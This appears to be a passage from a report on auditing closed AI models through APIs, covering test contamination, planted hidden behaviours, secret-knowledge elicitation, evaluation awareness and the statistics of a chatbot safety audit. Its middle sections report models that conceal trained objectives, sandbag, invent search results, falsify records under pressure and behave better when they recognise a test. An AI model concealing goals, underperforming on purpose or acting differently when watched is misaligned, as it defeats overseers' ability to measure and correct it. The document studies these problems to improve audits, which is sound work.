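Exposure to test material in training raises scores, while faulty tests mostly lower them, so an evaluator can't assume a score is too high or too low overall. Exposure can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning text showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

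OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its contamination check found fewer and milder cases. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better models, exposure to the tasks, or both, and the scores alone don't show which. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro for faults as well.

### Secret questions sent through an API

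Keeping a test private prevents its questions from spreading across the web, but the provider of a closed model still receives them, because the evaluator has to send them to the provider's servers. If the requests go through a reseller, the reseller can see them too.

Zhang and colleagues sent their GSM1k problems to the providers' APIs because they believed that providers don't usually train on such data, but they held back a small reserve. The answers also stayed private, because the worked examples in each prompt came from the public GSM8K. Withholding the answers helps, but a provider could easily solve school maths problems itself. It protects a test better when the answers are hard to produce, as with questions that take an expert several days.

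Contract terms on data retention are the cheapest protection. A provider can promise not to train on customers' requests and to delete them after a set period, though an outsider can't confirm the deletion. The evaluator should check whether the terms also bar staff from reading the questions and writing similar ones for the model to train on, which would be training on the test task. If the terms let the provider keep requests that its safety filters flag, it may keep the questions that most need protecting in a test of dangerous capabilities.

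With single-use items, the evaluator needs less trust. Each question goes to a provider once and then counts as public, so a leak can't affect the next audit. The cost is the constant need for new questions of equal difficulty. Scale AI's writers had to produce 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones, and expert-level questions cost far more. Reusing part of the test saves money and can reveal leaks. Suppose an evaluator tests a new snapshot on 200 old questions and 200 from an unused reserve. If the true score on both is 80%, the difference between the two results has a standard error of

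$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points. The old questions would therefore have to score about 8 points higher before the evaluator could confidently suspect a leak, so a small reserve can detect only a large one.

Secure execution would hide the questions from the provider during the test. The provider would load the model and the evaluator would load the questions into a sealed computing environment that releases only the agreed results. Hardware attestation, which Cai and colleagues favour for detecting substituted models, could give both sides signed evidence of what software is running inside. The evaluator would still have to trust the chip's maker and make sure that the model's answers stay in the environment, since they may repeat parts of the questions.

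This arrangement requires the provider's cooperation, so it suits a government institute or a contractor better than an academic with a paid account. The sealed copy may also lack the public endpoint's filters and system prompt. An academic can realistically rely only on single-use questions and the provider's retention terms, and should save the best questions for the most important audits.

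## Hidden behaviours left by training

Training data can leave a model with behaviours that tests may not reveal. One model in *AuditBench* gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An evaluator could ask it thousands of questions about chemistry, elections and code and see nothing odd, because none of the questions would trigger the behaviour.

Researchers planted that habit on purpose, but a developer can create one by accident. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program that earned a reward for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both habits earned the same reward in training, so a tester could tell them apart only by moving the coin.

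### A trained habit or an instruction?

A system prompt can produce the same answers as training. If a travel assistant keeps recommending one airline, the travel company may have written that preference into the system prompt, or the model may have learned it in training. An instruction affects only the products that include it, and the company can delete it quickly. A trained preference stays in the weights, so it can affect every product built on that version of the model.

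If the weights are public, the evaluator can run the model without a system prompt. Any preference that remains came from training. With a closed model, the evaluator controls only part of the prompt and has to rely on weaker evidence.

An evaluator can start by asking the same questions through several routes. If the bias appears in the travel assistant but not when the evaluator calls the same model with an empty system prompt, the cause is probably something the travel company added. If the bias appears through every route, training is a more likely cause, although the provider could be adding the same text to every request.

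The evaluator can also question two dated snapshots on the same day. If only the newer one shows a bias, that suggests training, because a provider that wanted the bias in its system prompts would have little reason to leave it out of the older model's. But providers do write different prompts for different models, so this isn't proof. If the bias instead appears overnight in a dated snapshot, whose weights are supposed to be fixed, a new instruction or another change to the service is more likely than new training.

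A contrary instruction, such as "treat all airlines equally", is less informative. It might suppress a trained habit as easily as a prompted one. If the habit persists, the cause could be training or a provider instruction that outranks the evaluator's.

Training and a prompt can also produce a behaviour together. During the AuditBench audits, each model had a system prompt stating that it was PRISM-4, made by the fictitious company Nexus Research. The prompt didn't mention the hidden behaviour, but some of the models had learned from documents that PRISM-4 behaves that way. An evaluator would have found nothing wrong in the system prompt, and might have missed the behaviour when testing with an empty one.

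### Searching for planted behaviours

To measure how well auditors find hidden behaviours, researchers plant one in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. That count is a poor guide to what an API customer could do, because it doesn't separate the teams by what they could inspect. Taylor and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), where black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

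People can't repeat the same auditing game, because they know the hidden behaviour after the first round. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that questions a model with whatever tools it has and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another model judges that at least one guess describes that behaviour.

The targets are versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests or invented citations about AI safety. Some learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then used an automated interrogator to extract admissions, and trained the models on rewritten answers that revealed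 nothing. For half of the models, they also penalised the original admissions during this training. Four combinations of training methods for each of the 14 behaviours make 56 models, and the agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access required | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat window or API | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Chat window or API | 30.9% |
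| Writing the start of the model's answer (prefilling), in bulk | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, in bulk | Control over the chat template | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, in bulk | Control over the chat template | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Model internals | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means that a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use the tools it had, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that was available.

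Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had not been penalised for admissions during training. On models trained with that penalty, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, partly because they sometimes misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

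This is weaker evidence against white-box access than it may seem, because Casper and colleagues count further training of the model as part of it, and AuditBench's agent could not do that. The best black-box tools also need more access than most API customers have. A chat API normally wraps every request in the provider's template, so the customer can't ask for plain text or make the model write the user's turn. An academic with a paid account would therefore get results closer to the 35.5% in the table's first row than to the 58.0%.

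The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Plain-text continuation succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58.0% and the groups were the same size, so the rate for models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. In the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations and penalised for admitting the behaviour, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An outside evaluator who doesn't know a model's training history can't tell which of these rates to expect.

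A search with a 35.5% success rate provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Even if the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing should lower that estimate only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.645}{0.5 \times 0.645 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 39\%$$

Repeating the search helps less than this arithmetic suggests, because the agent tends to miss the same behaviours each time. Using ordinary chat, it found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found deference to users who are wrong in only 17.

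### Secrets that a model uses but denies

The same techniques can work much better when the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third answered as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman.

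A small auditor model then had to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and for the user's gender it only had to choose between two answers. When Cywiński and colleagues started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", or had it write the user's turn, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. Neither technique worked well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it, but asking for it in another language helped.

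Reading the model's activations also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a question without using the secret, so the activations during a refusal may not contain it. These methods looked better than they were in an earlier draft because two of the models had been trained almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left an unusually clear trace in the activations. The methods' advantage shrank after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. A planted behaviour can therefore be easy to find for reasons that would not apply to a commercial model.

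### Questioning a student of the model

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried auditing a model indirectly through distillation, which trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first model's answers. If the student learns a hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it, an auditor may find out more from the student than from the original.

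The researchers collected answers to everyday requests from 14 of AuditBench's models, all trained on documents and not penalised for admitting their hidden behaviour. They then trained a separate student model on each model's answers, starting from the same Llama model that AuditBench had modified. To test whether the students' answers would help someone who didn't already know the hidden behaviour, they gave a few of them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to describe the behaviour without a list of candidates. A separate judge counted the description as correct if it at least identified the topic.

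| System prompt during questioning | Original admits the behaviour | Student admits it | Auditor correct from three of the original's answers | Auditor correct from three of the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States only the model's identity | 4% | 16% | 25% | 39% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% | 21% | 61% |
| Forbids denying a hidden goal | 22% | 65% | 38% | 78% |

With 20 answers and the third prompt, the results were closer, at 87% for students and 80% for originals. The students' answers also revealed the topic of a behaviour better than its details. For example, the auditor would notice a student's concern for animals but miss that the student withheld information from users who might harm them. With 50 answers, the auditor described the behaviour exactly in 49% of attempts for students and 62% for originals.

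The students learned some behaviours that their training examples could not have shown. One original model became more and more cheerful during a conversation, and its student admitted to this habit over 80% of the time despite learning only from single replies. Removing every example that openly displayed a behaviour did not significantly change the admission rates, so most of the information must have reached the students through subtler patterns in the text.

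The false alarms are a serious problem. Using the third prompt and 50 answers, the auditor concluded in only 8% of attempts that the ordinary Llama model had no hidden behaviour. In the other 92%, it usually described a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged, that the model had made up under pressure. Even if the auditor reported a hidden goal for every model that had one, it would do so almost as often for a harmless model, so a bare report that something is hidden would be almost worthless. A specific description that recurs across many answers would be stronger evidence.

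Prasanna and colleagues also chose the students in the table with hindsight. They saved many versions of each student during training and used the one whose answers disclosed its known behaviour most often. A real auditor would have to examine every version, which would take more work and produce more false alarms.

An outside evaluator of a closed model could seldom use this method. It worked well only when the student came from the same base model as the original. Students based on the smaller Llama 8B admitted their behaviour 18% of the time, less than the originals' 22%. The researchers also trained students on the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and training on text alone worked less well. A provider could use the method on its own model or let a contractor use it.

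Auditors also can't tell from distillation whether a behaviour came from training or from a system prompt. Prasanna and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a preference for an animal passed to student models about equally well from either source.

### From planted behaviours to commercial models

Political censorship in Chinese models provides a more realistic test because the researchers did not plant it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. Because the weights are open, the researchers could run the models themselves and rule out a hidden instruction from a provider.

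The main test used the 90 questions, from an initial 960, that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. The answers were compared with more than 1,500 facts drawn from GPT-4.1 mini and checked by another model. The table below compares the techniques with the results for planted behaviours.

| Technique | Planted behaviours | Censored models | Possible through an ordinary chat API? |
|---|---|---|---|
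| Starting the model's answer | Over 90% on two of three secrets | Revealed more facts | Only if the provider allows it |
| Having the model write the user's turn | Over 90% on two of three secrets | Less honest than with no technique | No |
| Continuing plain text | Best tool in AuditBench | Among the best | No |
| Filling the prompt with earlier examples | Ineffective | Among the best | Usually |

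Having the model write the user's turn was one of the best ways to uncover a planted secret, but it made the censored models less honest. Filling the prompt with examples made those models more honest but was less effective at uncovering a planted secret. The choice of examples may explain part of this difference. Cywiński and colleagues showed the model an assistant giving away secrets, while Casademunt and colleagues used 16 of the model's own truthful answers to general questions. Even unrelated chat improved honesty, so the extra text may have worked mainly by weakening the trained refusal.

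The two best black-box techniques also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. None of the techniques eliminated false answers. Further training in honesty about unrelated subjects had the largest effect on a smaller Qwen model, raising the share of facts it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%.

An API customer can also ask a model to check its own answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, and it judged their accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking the model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller Qwen model reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones.

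Censorship is still easier to audit for than most unplanned behaviour, because the developers trained it deliberately and the auditors knew which subjects to ask about and had a list of correct answers. The study shows that some techniques that work on research models also work on commercial ones, but it doesn't show that they would find behaviour nobody suspected. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented a report of search results. An auditor who didn't think to check the search results could have missed this.

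Unplanned behaviours may be harder to find than AuditBench's success rates suggest, because a short burst of training on one subject changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while habits acquired over months of varied training may be more diffuse. But they may also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to deny them. Before being trained not to confess, AuditBench's models often described their behaviour when asked if they had learned it from documents, but rarely if they had learned it from conversations. So a model that doesn't report a habit may be unable to describe it, even if it hasn't been trained to hide it.

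Models can start to reason about whether they are being tested without anyone training them to do so. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced this tendency in the company's model o3 by reading its reasoning at successive stages of training designed to improve its abilities. In tests of whether the model behaves well, the share of answers that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training had included no tests of that kind. An outsider would have struggled to discover this through an API, which gives no access to earlier stages of training and often hides the model's reasoning.

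### Good conduct on a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters because it can change how the model behaves. OpenAI's researchers report that it affected how often o3 misbehaved, and the speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a clear but partial change in covert behaviour when researchers altered the model's reasoning about being tested. Awareness doesn't always improve conduct, however. In several of OpenAI's tests, o3 misbehaved at a high rate while reasoning about how someone might be grading it.

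Anthropic's recent reports suggest that the problem persists. The company found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than its earlier models to mention being tested. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which did not always appear in the model's reasoning text. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on most measures of good conduct, but Anthropic noted "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

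Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate its awareness of being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the version before it. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the system card, the technical report published with the model, warned that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Ivanov reports in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research, which tested early versions of the model, said it could not properly assess the model's conduct, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

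The effect on an audit can be large. Let *q* be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, *r*_R its failure rate on those and *r*_U its rate on the others. The evaluator measures

$$r_{\text{test}} = q\,r_R + (1-q)\,r_U$$

Suppose the model recognises 90% of the prompts as tests and never fails on them. If the evaluator measures a 1% failure rate overall, the model fails on 10% of the prompts it doesn't recognise. The 10% figure is the better guide to real use if users' requests rarely look like tests.

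Finding no failures is also less informative. In the earlier example, no failures in 300 independent trials put the failure rate below about 1%. If the model recognised 80% of the prompts, and its behaviour on those reveals nothing about how it behaves elsewhere, only 60 trials count, and the bound rises to 4.9%. If it recognised 99%, only three trials count, and the failure rate in real use could be as high as 63%. An API customer doesn't know *q*, so can't correct for this.

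An unknown training history makes audit results harder to interpret. A model that behaves well on a test may have learned good conduct in general, or only how to behave on tests of that kind. Developers can turn misbehaviour found in real use into new tests, then train the model until it passes. An outside evaluator who later writes a similar test may be checking behaviour the model was already trained on. An evaluator who knew the training history could choose situations the developer hadn't used. A provider can describe that history, but outsiders need some way to check the description.

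Even a developer with the full training history may be unable to tell why a model's behaviour improved. One of OpenAI's tests puts the model under pressure to falsify records. Between the end of the training designed to improve o3's abilities and its release, its rate of misconduct on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet say whether o3 now behaved well for the right reasons or had stopped expressing the same reasoning.

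OpenAI trained a version of o3 to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases across a range of tests. The company warned that the model might have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

Højmark and colleagues devised a way to measure how much a model's honesty depends on what it expects a grader to reward. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set, graders rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, graders rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished. Both copies then took the same tests. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but then can't finish the task without it.

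If *h* is the share of honest answers, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = h(\text{grader rewards honesty}) - h(\text{grader rewards completion})$$

If the copy trained to believe that graders reward honesty is honest 90% of the time and the other copy 30%, the gap is 60 points. A model that is honest whatever it believes graders reward has a gap of zero. The gap was small for an early stage of o3's training and large for a late one. Both stages came before o3's safety training, so these results don't apply to the released model. The large gap shows that a good honesty score can depend on what a model believes about the grader, which an ordinary test would not reveal.

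This method requires the ability to train the model. Putting the same claims about the grader in a prompt is less reliable, because the model may not believe them. API customers can do more to make their tests realistic. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, improved the simulated environment in which it tests models. Models then had trouble telling real use from the same kinds of task run in the simulation. But when asked, they could still reliably identify tests of good conduct from the tasks themselves. An evaluator can therefore make a test of everyday work look real more easily than a test of whether a model will falsify records.

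## Designing an audit when the prompt and training history are unknown

Suppose a consumer group wants to know how often a popular chatbot gives unsafe advice about medicines. It has two pharmacists and some volunteers but no agreement with the provider, so it won't see the system prompt or the training data, or learn which model snapshot answered. It can still get a useful result if it tests a claim that doesn't depend on those facts and measures how much the answers vary. The group, the chatbot and the results below are invented, but the studies that guide the design are real.

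### Fixing the claim

The group chooses to measure the share of the chatbot's answers that are unsafe when an adult in Britain with a free account uses its website in September 2026 to ask an ordinary question in English about a common medicine. This is specific enough to test, unlike the claim that "the chatbot is unsafe". It excludes paid accounts, other languages and other companies' products built on the same model.

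The pharmacists need a definition of "unsafe" that they would both apply the same way. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* assessed 300 chatbot answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes. An answer counted as unsafe only if it had an identifiable way of causing harm, such as leading patients to change how they managed their condition. Being vague or overconfident wasn't enough. Twenty-eight answers (9.3%) met that standard, and some concerned changes to medication. The group adopts a similar definition and plans for about 10% of answers to be unsafe.

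The audit also needs a rule for refusals. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked each question three times, and Google's Gemini sometimes refused once, twice or every time. If a chatbot refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and gives unsafe advice 100 times, the unsafe rate is 10% of all replies but 12.5% of those that contain advice. The group will publish both figures, with the first as its main result. A refusal counts as safe unless the question describes an emergency and the reply doesn't direct the user to urgent help.

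Finally, the group decides what each possible result will mean. It considers one unsafe answer in 50 unacceptable, so its threshold is 2%.

| Result | Conclusion chosen in advance |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is above 2% | Warn members |
| None of the 200 test questions gets an unsafe answer | Report a rate below 2% for questions like these |
| Anything else | Publish the estimate without a verdict |
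| Answers to repeated control questions change sharply | Report the periods before and after separately |

The second row follows from the earlier calculation for zero failures. If each question is counted once, zero failures in 200 questions gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. One failure raises the bound to 2.4%, so the group could no longer report a rate below 2%.

A single alarming answer shouldn't trigger the warning either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to compare the evidence from a clean result with that from one failure. By the same method, one failure in 200 independent answers is almost four times as likely from a chatbot that fails 1% of the time as from one that fails 2% of the time. The failure proves that unsafe answers occur, but it is evidence for the 1% rate over the 2% rate.

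The group records all of this and its analysis program in a public register before asking the first question. Kaur recommends registration because it stops evaluators from redefining success once they know the results.

### Where to ask and what to ask

The claim is about consumers, so the group tests the website. Pinacho-Davidson argues that auditors who can't inspect a company or its model should focus on the finished application, where they can measure harm to particular users. He also treats a dangerous answer to an ordinary question as more serious than one that requires deliberate manipulation. His paper proposes these ideas without testing them, but both fit this audit.

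The group leaves web search on, as most users would. It turns memory off, because an account with 200 questions about medicines in its memory would no longer resemble an ordinary user's. It starts a new chat for each question.

The group picks 200 questions at random from 3,000 that callers asked a pharmacists' helpline, with personal details removed. The questions have never been online, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them, and they resemble ordinary use. A ready-made safety benchmark would be a poorer source. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Helpline callers may still differ from chatbot users, so the group will have to state where its questions came from.

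Volunteers send each question exactly as written and don't rephrase it to get a worse answer. Kaur counts a series of 100 follow-up questions, each based on the last reply, as one trial because the attempts depend on one another.

### How much 1,000 answers are worth

The group plans to ask each of the 200 questions five times, for 1,000 answers. But if the chatbot gives unsafe advice about a particular drug combination once, it will probably do so again, so the second answer adds little information. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures this. At 0, repeated answers to one question are no more alike than answers to different questions. At 1, they always agree. With *N* questions and *R* runs of each, the effective sample size is

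$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 238 independent answers. At a 10% failure rate, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{238}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

An analyst who treated all 1,000 answers as independent would report 1.9 points. Other ways of spending the same 1,000 answers give very different margins:

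| Questions | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 556 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 238 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 62 | 7.5 |

Adding questions therefore helps more than adding runs. Even with unlimited runs, 200 questions would provide no more information than 200/0.8, or 250, independent answers. The group settles for 200 because a pharmacist has to research the correct advice for each new question, which costs far more than repeating an existing one. The repeated runs also let the group measure the correlation and cover several accounts and dates.

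The correlation of 0.8 is a guess until the group has data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. But *Who Gets Named* (2026) found only 0.26 when it combined answers from four models to each prompt. In *GYROval* (2026), answers to the questions about cultural values hardly varied at temperature 0, so counting every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. In the medication audit, a correlation of 0.26 would give a margin of 2.7 points, and 0.95 would give 4.1. The group should report the margin for the correlation it measures.

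The 3.8-point margin applies if the group wants to generalise to other questions of the same kind. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes this from performance on the test's fixed questions. For the same 200 questions, the only uncertainty is how the answers vary from run to run, and the margin is about 0.8 points. The 1.9-point figure is therefore too narrow for new questions and too wide for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues found the same in their data, where treating all the runs as independent made the interval about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

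Questions can also be too similar to one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, built about 45 questions from each rule, and models' results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. If the group had written ten versions of each of 20 medication questions and the results were similarly correlated, its 200 questions would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Selecting questions at random from the helpline makes this overlap less likely. If several questions concern one drug, the group can calculate the margin of error by treating each drug, rather than each question, as a unit.

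Published results often omit the data needed for this calculation. Kaur cites, for example, Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which says that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

### Spreading the runs over accounts and dates

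Even a fixed, dated snapshot may perform better at some times than at others. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked one GPT-4o snapshot the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no long-term trend, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, with about 14 points between peak and trough. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages. They suggest that providers may use processing that takes less compute when servers are busy, but they couldn't observe this. The study used only one question, and *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found fairly stable averages for GPT-4.1 over five days that included a weekend.

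The group can't rule out such rhythms on its chatbot, so it chooses five dates across the month, including a weekend, and sends questions at different hours. It opens five free accounts and divides the 200 questions into five sets of 40. On each date, every account asks a different set, and each set moves to the next account for the following date. By the end, each question has been asked once on every date and once from every account. Because every date uses the same 200 questions, a difference between dates can't be due to harder questions on one of them.

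Suppose the pharmacists judge 100 of the 1,000 answers unsafe. The date totals, each out of 200, are 17, 23, 15, 26 and 19. As percentages, these have a variance of 5.0 squared points. Ordinary variation between runs would produce about 0.9, which leaves about 4 for the dates themselves, or a standard deviation of 2 points. The group does the same for accounts, then combines all four sources of variation:

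$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{200}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{5}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{1000}$$

Here *Q*, *D*, *A* and *R* stand for questions, dates, accounts and runs.

| Source | Standard deviation (points) | Number in the study | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 26.8 | 200 | 3.60 |
| Dates | 2.0 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Accounts | 1.0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Runs | 13.2 | 1,000 | 0.18 |

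The total is 4.78, which gives a margin of about 4.3 points. The simpler calculation gives 3.8 because it ignores the fact that an unusual date or account affects many questions at once. If the group had used one account on one date, the real margin would have been about 5.8 points, but the margin calculated from its data would still have been 3.8. These estimates are rough because they come from only five dates and five accounts.

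Each row also has a practical use:

- **Questions.** The large figure means that failures are concentrated. The 100 unsafe answers came from 28 questions, and 13 of those got an unsafe answer every time. The group can name those subjects in its warning.
- **Dates.** A large figure would suggest a change in the service or a dependence on load, and the group would need more dates.
- **Accounts.** Large differences could mean that users get different system prompts or models. The group would then open more accounts and compare them.
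- **Runs.** If this figure were larger, a user who asked the same question twice would often get conflicting advice.

Two tests with the same average score can differ in how that score varies. NIST's announcement describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models scored roughly 83%. On one, the models answered each question more consistently across repeated attempts, but their scores varied more between questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates them together. This method can give narrower intervals but needs more assumptions about the data. Simple averages are adequate for the medication audit because its rotation is balanced.

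To check whether the chatbot changed during the study, the group also adds eight control questions that got a mix of safe and unsafe answers in a small pilot, since a change is easiest to see where the answer could go either way. Every account asks each question twice on every date, which gives 80 control answers a day. The group leaves these answers out of the main rate because it chose the questions for their unsafe answers. If about half the control answers are unsafe, the difference between two dates has a margin of about 16 points, so the controls can reveal only a large change. Comparing the two answers an account gets to the same question on the same date also shows how much of the variation occurs when neither the account nor the date changes.

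Repeating questions on only two dates would be less informative. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compares ChatGPT's answers to the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026. Pairing the answers controls for differences in question difficulty. But with only one date in each period, the comparison can't distinguish a lasting change from an unusual day.

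### Choosing queries as the audit proceeds

The group fixes its questions in advance, but an auditor can sometimes save queries by using earlier answers to choose the next ones. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, do this to measure whether a scoring system works equally well for two groups of people. For a hate-speech detector, they use the AUC, here the chance that a hateful comment gets a higher score than a harmless one, and calculate the gap

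$$\Delta_{\text{AUC}} = \text{AUC}_0 - \text{AUC}_1$$

If the AUC is 0.92 for comments about one group and 0.78 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

The auditor starts with a large pool of labelled comments and gets the detector's scores for a small, balanced sample. The auditor trains two small language models that must both reproduce those scores closely. One is also trained to make the gap across the whole pool as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible, so the real gap should be somewhere between the two. The auditor then queries the detector on the comments where the two models disagree most, retrains both models, and repeats the process until the interval is narrow enough.

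The table shows how many queries it took to bring the average error over 20 repetitions below a target. The comparison method, stratified sampling, picks comments at random within each group.

| Audited system | Target error in the gap | Active selection | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
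| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving in queries, a factor of 41, came from a detector deliberately given a severe bias, with a gap of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1-mini, the more realistic case, the saving was about fivefold at the strict target. Its gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor could have met the looser target by guessing zero without sending any queries. Active selection did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

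The interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the hate-speech detector, but less often on GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models imitate less well. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval as a working guide in such cases. They also stress that the bounds apply only to the chosen measure, on the audited data, at one point in time. If the provider changed the model partway through the audit, the two small models would have to fit scores from both versions.

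The method would suit an audit of a CV-scoring service with thousands of labelled applications. It doesn't suit the medication audit, because the chatbot returns advice instead of a score. Active selection also deliberately picks unrepresentative cases, so the share of unsafe answers among them would be a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary questions.

### Testing the graders with planted errors

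The audit's result depends on the pharmacists as well as the chatbot. If they wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to fail 10% of the time. Using a language model to grade the answers wouldn't remove the problem, even if it graded each answer repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one test set, ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

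Planted flaws can reveal an auditor's errors, as the hidden behaviours in AuditBench did. Liu and Yang (2026) used them to test an auditor of models that predict death or disability after a stroke, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial, then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only send invented patients to a model and see its predictions. It examined each of the 32 models three times without being told which had planted flaws.

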